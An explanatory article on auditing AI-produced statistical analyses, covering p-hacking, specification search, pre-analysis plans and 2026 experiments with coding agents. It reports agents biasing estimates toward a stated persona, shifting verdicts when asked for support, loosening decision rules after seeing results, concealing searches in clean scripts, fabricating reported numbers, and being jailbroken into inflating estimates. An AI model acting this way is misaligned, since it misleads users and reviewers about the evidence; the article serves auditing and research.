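# Auditing statistical analyses produced by AI: analysis plans, execution logs, code review and specification disclosure

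## How a search through analyses produces false findings

An AI analyst is an AI system that writes and runs the code for a data analysis and reports the result. It is typically a coding agent, a large language model with tools for reading files and for writing and running programs. Such agents came into wide use in early 2025. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from February and March 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, used them regularly. An audit of an AI analyst's work, like any statistical review, checks whether the method is suitable, the code works and the numbers are correct. It also has to cover how many other analyses the system ran before arriving at the one it reports, and what it would have reported if the data had been different, because the finished report shows neither.

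### Tests, specifications and a worked example

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, usually that the effect is zero. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true and the statistical model is correct. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. A false positive is a significant result when there is no effect. An analyst who chooses a single valid test in advance will get a false positive in 5% of studies of treatments that do nothing, because p-values in such studies are spread evenly between 0 and 1. That 5% is a property of the whole procedure over many hypothetical datasets, including how the analyst chose the test.

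In an invented example, a city offers job training to low-paid workers, fills the places by lottery, and asks an AI analyst whether the programme raised earnings. The data contain three outcomes: monthly pay after six months, monthly pay after twelve months, and total pay over the first year. The analyst could use any of four samples: all applicants, applicants aged 25 to 54, applicants with complete records, or all applicants except the 1% with the highest previous earnings. It could also adjust for any of four sets of covariates (background characteristics that a regression holds constant): none; age and sex; age, sex and education; or all three plus previous earnings. These choices allow 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 analyses. The report to the city presents one of them, which examines monthly pay after twelve months among applicants aged 25 to 54, adjusts for age, sex and education, and gives p = 0.03.

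Each of the 48 is a specification, meaning one complete set of choices about outcome, sample, covariates, model and method of inference. In this example, the model and method of inference stay the same throughout. An estimand is the exact quantity that the analysis should estimate. Because a lottery decided who got a place, changing the covariate set does not change the estimand. Changing the outcome or the sample does, so the 48 specifications have 12 different estimands, all of which fit the city's question. Two analysts who seem to disagree may only have measured different things, so Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, gave every AI analyst in their experiments a fixed estimand.

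A specification search means running several specifications and choosing among them after seeing their results. This is ordinary and useful exploration, provided the report describes it. P-hacking is an undisclosed specification search that aims for statistical significance. Users can ask for it quite openly. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), on randomised tests of product changes, quotes a user who asked a company's AI agent whether the treatment group reached significance in any seven-day period.

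### How fast the error rate grows

Suppose that the training had no effect on anyone's pay and, for now, that the tests are independent. Each test has a 0.95 probability of giving a p-value above 0.05, so the probability that all k tests do is 0.95^k. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 1 − 0.95^k. By the same reasoning, the smallest of k p-values is at or below any other value u with probability 1 − (1 − u)^k.

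| Independent tests (k) | Chance that the smallest p is 0.05 or less | Chance that the smallest p is 0.03 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% |
| 10 | 40% | 26% |
| 20 | 64% | 46% |
| 48 | 91% | 77% |

An analyst who runs all 48 specifications on a programme with no effect and keeps the best result will thus get a p-value as low as the city's 0.03, or lower, about three times in four. The smallest of 48 independent p-values averages 1/49, or roughly 0.02, which is slightly lower than the city's result. Searching only some of the time also raises the false-positive rate. One simulation by Gunsilius and colleagues uses a selector that takes the smallest of six independent p-values with probability 0.8 and otherwise picks one at random. Their formula gives this selector a false-positive rate of 22% at the 0.05 threshold.

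Real specifications are not independent. The 48 regressions use largely the same people, and pay after six months predicts pay after twelve. When two tests nearly coincide, running the second adds little to the chance of a false positive, and if all 48 tests were identical, the rate would be only 5%. The rate for the job-training data lies between 5% and the rate for 48 independent tests. If the choice of covariates made no difference to the p-values and the 12 pairs of outcome and sample were independent, the rate would be 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the choice of sample made no difference either, three tests would remain and the rate would be 14%, still nearly three times the 5% that the report implies.

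Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011), in *False-Positive Psychology*, measured the effect of this kind of overlap by simulation. They drew 15,000 random samples with no real effect and analysed them using four common kinds of flexibility, which they called researcher degrees of freedom. Testing two outcomes with a correlation of 0.5, and also their average, produced a false positive in 9.5% of samples, compared with 14% for three independent tests. Adding ten observations per group whenever the first test was not significant gave a rate of 7.7%. The option of controlling for gender or its interaction with the treatment gave 11.7%, and the option of dropping one of three experimental conditions gave 12.6%. Combining all four raised the rate to 60.7%. With a stricter threshold of 0.01, the combined rate was still 21.5%, about twenty-one times the nominal rate.

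They also ran the experiment on people. Twenty students listened to either the Beatles' "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, and the write-up reported that, going by their dates of birth, the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger (p = 0.040). The numbers were genuine, but the write-up omitted that 34 students had taken part, that a third group had heard a children's song, that the researchers had checked for significance after every ten or so participants, and that they had collected a dozen other measures and picked the father's age from these as a covariate. Without that covariate, the p-value was 0.33. As a remedy, they proposed that authors disclose their rule for ending data collection, list every variable and condition, and show the results without the covariates and with the excluded observations put back. They conceded that this would not stop wilful deception.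 But they thought most researchers do not set out to deceive, and instead find good reasons for the option that gives significance when a choice is ambiguous.

### Choices made after seeing the data

Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that the problem can arise even when a researcher runs only one test. If y is the data and φ is the set of analytic choices, a researcher who preregisters fixes φ beforehand and computes the test T(y; φ). A researcher who goes fishing computes the test for many values of φ and reports the best result. Gelman and Loken think that most researchers instead compute a single test but choose it based on the data, and would have chosen a different one had the data been different, so the procedure is really T(y; φ(y)).

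In a simple version of the job-training case, the AI analyst prints the average pay of lottery winners and losers after six and twelve months, sees that the gap is wider at twelve, and tests only that one. If the two gaps are independent and equally precise, the wider gap always has the smaller p-value, so the false-positive rate is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%, the same as if the analyst had run both tests and kept the better result. The rate can rise just as much when better-looking evidence only makes an analysis more likely to be chosen. Gunsilius and colleagues consider an agent that reports an analysis with probability 1 − p, where p is the analysis's p-value. Among the datasets on which the agent reports that analysis, the chance of a p-value at or below u is 2u − u², which is again 9.75% at u = 0.05.

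Gelman and Loken take their examples from psychology. Two studies in the same journal in 2013 compared women at different points of the menstrual cycle. One compared days 6 to 14 with all other days and reported an effect in the whole sample. The other compared days 7 to 14 with days 17 to 25, left out the remaining days, and reported an effect that differed between single and married women. Each choice has a rationale, and Gelman and Loken accept that the researchers were not fishing for significant results.

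Researchers often answer such criticism by saying that they ran only the analysis in the paper. But a p-value is by definition about datasets that did not occur, so it depends on what the researchers would have done with them. Another answer is that a paper should report what was found, and that different data would rightly have led to a different paper. Gelman and Loken have some sympathy with this, but they point out that nobody who accepts it can use the p-value to claim that chance alone would produce such a result less than 5% of the time. They conclude that the evidence is weaker than it looks, not that the findings are false, and they add that the problem is smaller when effects are large, samples are big and measurements are precise.

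*The ASA Statement on p values* (2016), from the American Statistical Association, opposes selective reporting and asks for full disclosure of the analyses behind a p-value. In *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, Gelman (2016) agreed that readers need to know how many analyses the researchers ran and which ones, but argued that readers also need to know what the researchers would have run on other data. This is hardly possible to check with human researchers, but an AI analyst can start afresh from the same instructions on altered data. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to construct a corrected p-value.

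### What an AI analyst does, step by step

The language model only produces text. A program called the harness executes the commands in that text and adds their output to the context, which is everything the model takes in before it writes more. A run is the whole process from the first instruction to the final answer. A run on the job-training data would go roughly as follows.

1. The AI analyst reads the city's question, the description of the variables and the data files, and prints summaries. If these include the pay of winners and losers separately, selection can already enter here, before any test.
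2. It writes a script that sets the outcome, sample, covariates and model. A script can hide a search within itself, for example a loop over all 48 specifications that prints only the smallest p-value.
3. The harness runs the script. This step is mechanical and involves no choice.
4. The estimates and p-values enter the context, and from this point every further choice may depend on them.
5. The analyst revises. It may correct a real error or add a sensible covariate, and it may also drop a sample because the result was weak. In the code these can look alike.
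6. It picks one result for the report and words the conclusion. Selection can enter in both, since a mixed set of estimates leaves room for a verdict of "supported" or "inconclusive".

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) distinguishes exploration (which specifications the agent tries) from selection (which of them it reports). These correspond to revising and reporting in the list above. Each agent in the study fit 100 specifications over ten rounds and could see the results of earlier rounds. An analysis of this size took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so a search through 48 specifications no longer takes much effort. Agents also need little prompting to produce false findings. When Gunsilius and colleagues asked four recent agents for a compelling finding in simulated data with no effects, 54% to 98% of the agents' reports contained significant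 results.

The user can also search through analyses by repeating a request in new sessions. A model keeps no memory between sessions unless the harness stores notes for it, so if a user dislikes the first answer and starts again, the second report will not mention the first. *Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who tries four specifications with an AI assistant and passes the most favourable one to the finance team, believing that each step improved the analysis. The paper argues that hiding a specification search once took some effort, whereas with an AI assistant there is no auditable record unless the analyst deliberately creates one. Agents that work through a harness produce a log of each run, but someone has to keep the logs, including those of abandoned runs.

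### Three faults and four controls

One way the city's report could be bad is that the analysis is wrong. For instance, if the code compared only people who had a job after twelve months, it would undo the lottery's randomization, because the training may itself affect who has a job. A statistician can find this error by reading the script.

The reported result could also be made up, such as a coefficient that no script produced. In pilot runs, Bertran and colleagues saw some AI analysts write confident reports on made-up results and others repeat published findings from memory without analysing the data. They therefore gave the full transcript of every run to an AI auditor, a separate AI system, so that it could compare the reported numbers with the actual output.

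A sound analysis chosen for its result is harder to detect than a flawed one. Even if the script runs, the numbers reproduce and the method suits the data, a p-value of 0.03 from that analysis overstates the evidence. Reviewers who see only the chosen analysis have little to object to. In a study by Miao and colleagues, AI agents drew opposing conclusions from the same data, yet 137 of their 160 reports passed an AI review for major methodological errors.

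Four controls address this last fault. An analysis plan is a dated document that fixes the specification and the decision rule before the analyst, human or AI, sees any results. An execution log records every command, script version and output, including those left out of the report. In a code review, a reviewer checks the scripts for loops, discarded models and other traces of an undisclosed search. Specification disclosure presents the reported result alongside those from all the other defensible specifications, which in the city's case are the remaining 47.

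## How AI systems search, select and report when they analyse data

The city in the job-training example has one report and cannot see how the AI analyst arrived at it. Researchers who study AI analysts can run the same analyst dozens of times on the same data, keep every script, and change one passage of the instructions between runs. Several groups did this in 2026 and measured how much an analyst searches when nobody steers it, and what changes when the instructions contain an opinion or ask for a particular answer.

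### One dataset, many analysts

The experiments on AI analysts take their design from many-analyst studies, in which independent research teams test one hypothesis on one dataset. Two of the experiments reuse the same human study, so they can be compared directly. Analysts test whether immigration reduces public support for the welfare state. They combine national immigration figures with data from the International Social Survey Programme, a repeated survey of people in dozens of countries on whether the government should provide jobs, health care, housing and other support. They usually summarise the result as an average marginal effect, which here is the change in support associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the immigrant share of the population.

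In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) used the human study to look for political bias. The 158 researchers, in 71 teams, stated their position on immigration policy before they estimated 1,253 regression models. The estimated effects of immigration on support for welfare ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Researchers who favoured tighter immigration laws tended to find that immigration lowers support, and those who favoured looser laws tended to find the opposite.

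Other groups have applied the design to other data. Gao and Xiao ran 150 agents on one dataset. Huang, Menkveld and Yu (2026), in *AI "Errors"*, had AI models repeat an experiment that 164 human teams had carried out, and found that the models' results were distributed differently from the human teams' results.

### Analyses without any steering

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, gave the immigration question to two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.5), both at very high effort settings. Each agent completed 20 separate runs without human help or memory of earlier runs. In each run, it wrote a research design, then the code, then a conclusion, and it could install software and search the web. For comparison, the researchers randomly selected 20 of the 73 teams in the original human study.

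| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specifications run, average | 15.9 | 52.9 | 17.9 |
| Specifications run, range | 1 to 54 | 14 to 107 | 2 to 58 |
| Specifications implied by the plan, average | 9.8 | 20.3 | 18.6 |
| Estimates negative and significant | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Estimates not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |
| Estimates positive and significant | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
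| Concluded that the data support the hypothesis | 8 of 72 (nearly all teams) | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Claude Code ran about three times as many specifications as Codex with the same neutral instructions. Many of the repeated models in these runs were robustness checks on one preferred specification, which reviewers usually want to see. A high specification count alone is therefore poor evidence of p-hacking.

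Every Claude Code run also estimated more specifications than its plan called for, 2.6 times as many on average. Codex stayed close to its plans on average, but its individual runs varied widely, and three stopped after two models. These comparisons are rough because Alizadeh and colleagues counted a plan's specifications by multiplying the number of outcomes by the number of immigration measures, so a check that only changed the covariates would count as exceeding the plan.

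A neutral run can produce many estimates that would support a biased report. Across 20 runs, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates, of which about 19%, or roughly ten per run, were negative and significant. Anyone who wanted to claim that immigration erodes support for welfare could have quoted those estimates, although Claude Code reached that conclusion in only two runs.

The agents made choices that human researchers had not. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 methodological decisions for every model, and among some 857,000 pairs of an agent's model with a model from another group, no pair matched on all of them. For example, the two main measures of immigration are the stock (the share of residents who are foreign-born) and the flow (net migration over a period). Claude Code's main specification put both in the same regression, while Codex entered them separately, as did all 342 sampled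 human models. Both choices have a rationale, but they estimate slightly different effects, since a joint model estimates the effect of the stock with the flow held constant.

Claude Code's conclusions also depended on its analytic choices far more than its estimates did. Fifteen influential decisions explained about 1% of the variation in estimates within its runs, but 60% of the variation in its verdicts (measured as deviance, a statistic for categorical outcomes). For Codex, the figures were 22% and 26%. Anyone who reads only the summary of a Claude Code run is therefore relying on the part that depends most on how the agent set up the analysis.

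In a separate test, both agents tried to reproduce 72 published coefficients from the 2014 paper behind the human study. They reproduced all 72 with the original code. With only the description of the methods, they matched almost none exactly, but got the sign and significance right for 69% (Claude Code) and 78% (Codex). Much of the gap came from details missing from the paper, such as how to treat a value that marks income as missing, which could change the sample by up to about 1,000 respondents per outcome. An auditor who reruns an analysis from its written description should expect small differences in the numbers, cannot treat them as a sign that the analyst invented the result, and needs the script to check exact numbers.

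### What a stated belief does to a search

None of these runs gave the agent a reason to prefer one answer, but in practice users often reveal what they expect or hope to find. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) distinguishes a model's intelligence, its capacity to reach correct conclusions, from its integrity, the stability of its conclusions when it sees cues irrelevant to the analysis, such as a user's opinion about immigration. Tests that only score correct answers under neutral instructions do not measure how a model responds to such cues.

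Miao and colleagues tested the effect of such opinions on analyses of four questions: immigration and support for welfare, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass index. For each question they wrote two personas, short descriptions of scientists with opposing views. On immigration and coffee, the personas disagreed about the direction of the effect. On the other two questions, one persona believed in the effect and the other doubted it. No persona asked for a particular result, and all ended with a request for rigorous analysis. The team ran Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6 20 times under each of the eight personas, producing 160 reports.

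The instructions required the agent to search through 100 specifications in ten rounds, varying the outcome, exposure, method, sample, period, constructed variables and covariates. The agent then had to choose one specification as its main finding and write a clean script that reproduced only that one, with no comments and no code for the other 99. Anyone with the script could reproduce the reported number but would find no trace of the search.

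On the immigration question, the average effects reported under the two personas differed by 0.020. The gap between human researchers with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents' gap was 72% as large. The Z statistic, which measures the strength of evidence as the estimate divided by its standard error, differed by 5.7 between agents with opposing personas but by only 0.6 between the human groups. Agents also reported effects in line with their personas on the other three questions.

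In the first round of the search, agents with opposing personas produced nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. The gap widened from round to round as each agent looked at its results and decided what to try next. Miao and colleagues attribute the gap's substantial growth between the first and tenth rounds to exploration. On every question, the reported result was more favourable to the persona than the tenth-round average, and they attribute this further step, which was also substantial, to selection.

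Logs from the immigration runs show how analyses can diverge without an obvious error. Two agents fitted simple regressions and got similar small negative estimates. The agent with the anti-immigration persona took them as evidence that immigration lowers support for welfare. The agent with the pro-immigration persona suspected that differences between countries explained them, so it added country fixed effects, terms that absorb stable differences between countries. A statistician could defend that step. It was also not an easy way to get a positive result, because across all the specifications the agents logged, country fixed effects made a positive conclusion less likely.

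The choice of immigration measure mattered more. Specifications that used flows had about five times the odds of a positive conclusion, after adjustment for the other choices, while those that used stocks had about one-ninth the odds. Compared with agents with the anti-immigration persona, those with the pro-immigration persona had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks. Across the other choices too, the more positive the results an option tended to give, the more the pro-immigration agents used it relative to the anti-immigration agents (a rank correlation of 0.72).

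A similar gap remained when Miao and colleagues fixed the estimand, requiring every agent to report the effect of the migrant stock on a composite score of welfare support, so flexibility about what to measure does not account for the whole effect. The gap also remained when they replaced Claude Code with Codex running GPT-5.4.

They then shuffled the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave, which broke any real link with attitudes to welfare but left the rest of the data unchanged. Agents with opposing personas still reported opposing effects, with a gap of 0.008 (p = 0.000001), 40% of the gap on the real data. Since the shuffled figures contained no systematic effect of immigration, the disagreement must have come from the search.

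This experiment shows how a belief affects a search that an agent was told to run, but not that an agent with a belief will begin a long search on its own. The agents were also given slightly more than a view. The immigration personas described a scientist who approaches data from that perspective and trusts their own judgment about which findings are credible, and in each round the agent was instructed to recall its perspective.

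### What reviewers could see

Miao and colleagues then tested whether an AI reviewer would have rejected the opposing reports. They used Codex with GPT-5.4 so that no model reviewed its own work. It passed 86% of the reports, and this rate hardly changed over three repetitions. Reports on one side of a question did not pass significantly more often than reports on the other.

People with PhD-level training in statistics or related fields reviewed a sample of 40 reports, three to each report, without knowing that an AI system had produced them. At least two of the three reviewers passed 31 reports (78%). Individual reviewers passed 69% on average, and they often disagreed about which reports to fail. Their agreement score was 0.30, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The AI reviewer reached the same verdict as the human majority on 28 of the 40 reports.

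The reviewers had no way to detect a hidden search, so these rates do not measure how well they would detect one. They saw a structured summary of a single specification, covering its outcome, exposure, sample, covariates, model and method of inference. The summaries did not describe the other 99 specifications, and the examples that Miao and colleagues published contain no estimate or p-value. Reviewers judged whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis, under instructions that a different choice of measure, sample or model was not a mistake. A second AI agent had already checked each script and repaired its method of inference where necessary, so the pass rates apply to corrected analyses.

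Reviewers often have to work with the same information, because a careful methods section describes the specification in about this much detail. They then judge whether that specification is sound. In this experiment, most reports on both sides of each question met that standard. More or better reviewers of the same summaries could not have identified which specifications an agent chose for their results, because that requires information about the specifications the report leaves out.

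A user whose report fails review can also cheaply try again. At $1.68 per run, the 160 analyses cost about $270, and each specification cost less than two cents. If each report has a 78% chance of passing, independently of the others, a user who can try twice has a 95% chance of getting at least one through. Agents in the Social Catalyst Lab's APE project have already written 651 papers evaluating programmes, with no human guidance, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35* (2026), which introduces an attempt to check the papers for p-hacking.

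### When the user asks for support

Some users state an opinion and also ask for results that fit it. Alizadeh and colleagues repeated their immigration experiment, this time instructing the agent to try other defensible analyses and choose the results closest to the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policy. They did not ask the agent to invent anything or use an unsound method.

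Of Claude Code's 20 runs, 18 now concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, compared with 2 of 20 under neutral instructions. Its estimates changed far less. The average share of negative and significant estimates in a run rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with 20 runs. Codex's results changed little on either measure. The number of its runs that concluded in favour of the hypothesis rose from 3 to 5, and its average share of negative and significant estimates rose from 23.4% to 24.7%.

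The reversal is easier to explain given that a neutral run already contains about ten supporting estimates. Claude Code needed only to give these more weight in its conclusion, not to find new ones. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged over every model that a run produced, including those that played no part in its conclusion, so their figures would change little if the agent ran much the same models but emphasised different ones.

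The agent left itself room to do this by often writing plans without a decision rule. Under neutral instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans (12 elsewhere in the paper) stated a rule, such as requiring a negative and significant effect on at least four of six outcomes. Under the confirmatory instruction, 8 plans did, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan fell from 10 to 2. At least 10 of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule found support for the hypothesis, compared with 2 of the 9 neutral runs without one. The absence of a rule therefore did not produce a biased verdict on its own, but it left the agent free to reach one when the user asked for it.

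The AI openly loosened a standard in only three runs. In one, it adopted a rule after seeing that 16 of 18 main estimates pointed in the desired direction, significant or not. In another, it had planned to rely on a composite measure, found no significant effect on it, and switched to a looser count of results. In the third, it treated a p-value of 0.10 as support. An auditor could find these cases by comparing the plan with the conclusion, but that would not help in the more common case, where the plan set no criterion for support.

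Codex responded differently. Three of its confirmatory plans had a section with a decision rule, and none of its neutral plans did. Five confirmatory runs and one neutral run used rules that allowed either of two results to count, for example a significant negative effect of the stock or of the flow. Such a rule raises the false-positive rate just as running two tests and keeping the better result does, even though the threshold for each test stays at 0.05.

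Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the bias in their setting lies in interpretation, not estimation. Claude Code's results fit that conclusion well, but the evidence on Codex is more ambiguous. Codex's share of positive and significant estimates fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. They take this as a sign that the instruction did not steer its choice of specifications, because the instruction asked for more negative effects. But positive estimates count against the hypothesis, so reporting fewer of them would also suit a user who wanted support for it. The confidence intervals overlap, so the change may be due to chance.

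In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) tested how prompts affect the estimates that coding agents produce. They ran 640 sessions, ten for each combination of two agents, eight prompts and data from four papers with null or near-null results. Inflation is easier to see with such data because the published estimates are near zero. According to Miao and colleagues' summary, standard or directional wording shifted the estimates only modestly, but explicit prompting could jailbreak the agents into inflating them. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something it would otherwise refuse. An agent that refuses one request to p-hack may therefore comply when the same request is worded differently.

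### Whether a belief alone is enough

Miao and colleagues contrast their finding that a belief is sufficient with the modest effects of framing in earlier work, citing Asher and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues. "Modest" does not describe Bertran and colleagues' results very well, since the rates at which their AI analysts supported a hypothesis differed by 34 to 66 percentage points between the most sceptical and the most confirmation-seeking personas. The difference is probably this large partly because a support rate measures verdicts, which also moved much more than estimates in Claude Code's confirmatory runs. A persona that seeks confirmation is also closer to an instruction than to a belief.

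The results of Miao and colleagues conflict more sharply with those of Alizadeh and colleagues. Both teams tested how a stated belief affects analyses of the immigration question. In a further set of 20 runs per agent, Alizadeh and colleagues opened the prompt by describing a social scientist who believes that immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The average standardised effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents, a tiny change away from that belief. The number of runs that supported the hypothesis rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. Claude Code included more countries and Codex used fixed effects more often, but none of these individual changes was statistically detectable.

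| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 as a check | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
| Comparison | Pro-immigration against anti-immigration | Anti-immigration against no stated belief |
| Form of the belief | A paragraph, with a reminder in every round | One sentence at the start |
| Specifications per run | 100, in ten rounds | Up to the agent; on average 53 and 18 under neutral instructions |
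| Estimate compared | The one that the agent chose to report | The average of all that it ran |

The comparison groups account for some of the difference, because two opposing beliefs should produce a wider gap than one belief and a neutral prompt. Even among the human teams, Alizadeh and colleagues found only a small difference, with 28% of anti-immigration researchers' estimates negative and significant, compared with 25% of neutral researchers' estimates.

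Search length also matters, at least for Codex. In Miao and colleagues' data, the gap was close to zero after the first ten specifications, and a typical neutral Codex run in the other experiment ended after about 16. A short search does not explain why Claude Code's estimates did not move, because Claude Code ran the equivalent of five rounds. Averaging over a whole run would hide any selection at the end, but it should still show a drift in exploration.

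Selection should also have affected the verdicts, but the experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues was too small to show whether it did. Taken at face value, Claude Code's counts suggest that a stated belief raised the rate of support from 10% to 25%. An experiment would need about 100 runs per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase of that size, and this one had 20. Its result rules out an effect as large as that of the confirmatory instruction, but not a moderate one.

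Another possible reason is that the models in Alizadeh and colleagues' experiment, which were newer and ran at higher effort, are less responsive to a stated opinion. The change of supplier is unlikely to be the cause, because Miao and colleagues saw similar gaps with Claude Code and Codex.

The most plausible reading is that a belief shifts the estimates when the agent searches for a long time, sees its results as it goes, is reminded of the belief and has to report a single specification. The effect is small or absent without those conditions. A direct request for support, however, can change the verdict even in a shorter search. No experiment has yet varied these conditions one at a time. The two procedures also differed in when the agent made its choices. Alizadeh and colleagues had their agents write a research design, which they treat as the counterpart of a human team's preregistered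 plan, while Miao and colleagues had theirs revise the analysis after every ten results. Running the ten-round search with and without a written design would show whether the design kept the estimates steady.

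## What an analysis plan has to fix in advance

An analysis plan limits an AI analyst only on the decisions it settles in advance. Many of the research designs that Claude Code wrote for Alizadeh and colleagues had no rule for what would count as support, which left room to reach the conclusion the user wanted.

Ofosu and Posner (2023), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, judged precision with a test from the economist Ben Olken. Two programmers are each given the plan and asked to prepare the data for a variable. If they have to ask questions or get different answers, the plan is too vague. Ofosu and Posner examined 195 plans that researchers in political science and economics registered between 2011 and 2016, mostly for experiments, and counted how many fixed each part of the analysis.

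### The parts of a plan

The estimand specifies the people, the comparison, the outcome and the date. "The effect of the programme" could mean the effect of winning a place, including on winners who never attended, or the effect of attending on those who did. Fixing the estimand in advance stops the analyst from changing the question after seeing the results. The 48 job-training specifications cover 12 estimands, so choosing one leaves four specifications, which differ only in their covariates.

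An outcome described only as "monthly pay" can still be constructed in several ways. An analyst can include or ignore second jobs, and can count a person without work as earning zero or as missing. An analyst who takes the logarithm of pay silently drops everyone who earned nothing, because zero has no logarithm, and so compares only people with jobs. If the plan defines the outcome precisely enough to program, the analyst can't later pick whichever measure shows an effect. Ofosu and Posner judged 77% of primary outcomes clear. The unclear ones included "political participation" with no measure attached, and indexes promised without instructions for building them.

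A rule for the sample and exclusions stops analysts from dropping people because their data weaken the result. The rule has to cover extreme values, but only 8% of the plans covered them. Missing data need their own rule, because leaving out everyone with a blank field is also an exclusion, and filling in the blanks can give a different estimate. A quarter of the plans had one.

Analysts can easily search for a result by changing the covariates, because they can nearly always justify adding or dropping one. A single covariate was enough to produce the Beatles result. The plan should therefore list every covariate by name. In 44% of the plans, Ofosu and Posner could not tell how many control variables the researchers meant to use, often because of phrases such as "demographic characteristics".

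Fixing the model (ordinary linear regression, for example) removes the freedom to try several estimation methods, and 68% of the plans did this. Only 37% fixed the method for standard errors, a choice that is easy to overlook because it doesn't change the estimate. Suppose the training raised pay by an estimated $100 a month. If one method gives a standard error of $46 and another gives $55, the p-values are 0.03 and 0.07, so an analyst who is free to pick the method can decide whether the result is significant at the 5% level.

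The decision rule specifies which results lead to which conclusion, which removes the freedom to call a mixed set of results "supported". It also has to account for the number of tests, because a researcher can define 50 hypotheses perfectly and still pick among them afterwards. 8% of the plans contained more than 50. One protection is a multiple-testing adjustment, which makes the threshold stricter as tests are added. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of tests. Even with only the three outcomes, the threshold is 0.017, so the city's p-value of 0.03 would fail. Of the plans with more than five hypotheses, 29% committed to some adjustment.

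Finally, the plan needs instructions for when an assumption fails. For example, lottery winners may not turn up, or the city may lose track of more losers than winners. An analyst who chooses a fix after seeing the results can pick the one that gives the answer they want. Only 13% of the early plans dealt with people who did not follow their assigned treatment, and only 20% dealt with chance differences between the groups. Nobody can foresee every problem, so some research groups keep standard operating procedures, a set of defaults for whatever a plan does not mention. Only 3% of the early plans relied on such procedures. A city that uses the same AI analyst repeatedly could include the defaults in the instructions for every run.

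### A vague and a precise plan for the job-training data

Suppose the city had filed this plan: "We will estimate the effect of the training on the monthly pay of working-age applicants, with a regression that controls for background characteristics, leaving out incomplete or extreme records where appropriate."

The plan is worded like many real plans. It rules out total pay over the first year and regressions without covariates, but it allows both measures of monthly pay, all four samples and three of the four covariate sets. That leaves 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 of the 48 specifications, including the one in the city's report.

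A precise plan takes more space, though not much:

| Part | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average effect of winning a place on monthly pay twelve months later, among everyone in the lottery, whether or not the winners attended |
| Outcome | Gross pay from all employers in the twelfth full month after the draw, from the payroll tax file; zero for people with no employer that month; no logarithm, no cap |
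| Sample | Everyone in the draw (expected number: 2,400); no exclusions for age or earnings |
| Missing data | Leave out applicants whom the city cannot match to the tax file; give missing education its own category; replace missing previous earnings with the average and add a variable that marks the gap |
| Covariates | Age in years; sex; education in four categories; average monthly pay in the year before the draw |
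| Model | Ordinary least squares regression |
| Standard errors | Robust to unequal variances (the HC2 formula); two-sided test |
| Decision rule | "Raised pay" if the estimate is positive and p is below 0.05; "lowered pay" if it is negative and p is below 0.05; otherwise "no clear effect"; print the estimate and its 95% confidence interval in every case |
| If an assumption fails | If the unmatched share differs between winners and losers by more than 5 percentage points, report "inconclusive" |

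Only one specification fits the plan, and the city's report does not include it. The report used a narrower age range and left out previous earnings, so a reader with the plan would see two deviations and could ask for the planned result. The last row cannot raise the false-positive rate, because it can only withdraw a claim.

The same arithmetic as before gives the chance of at least one significant result when the training does nothing:

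| Assumption about the specifications | No plan (48) | Vague plan (24) | Precise plan (1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 91% | 71% | 5% |
| Covariates make no difference | 46% | 34% | 5% |
| Neither covariates nor sample make a difference | 14% | 10% | 5% |

The vague plan halves the number of specifications but removes only about a quarter of the excess over 5% in the first row, 30% in the second and just under half in the third. The real gap is wider because the count of 24 excludes choices about standard errors and missing data, which the vague plan also leaves open.

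A precise plan can still be a bad one. If the city's plan had limited the sample to people with jobs, the AI analyst could have followed it exactly and produced a biased estimate.

### How much detail an AI analyst needs

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) in effect ran a large two-programmer test. They took 48 economics and political science papers whose results the Institute for Replication, a research network, had already reproduced with the original code. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper and blanked out the numbers in its tables. AI agents then received the description, the empty tables and the original data, and had to write the analysis from scratch. The agents were not allowed to open the paper or its code, and the team searched the logs for breaches.

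The best of seven combinations of model and harness was OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. Of the coefficients it produced, 91% had the right sign, compared with 68% for always guessing "positive". Over 80% fell within the original 95% confidence interval, but only 43% came within 2% of the published value.

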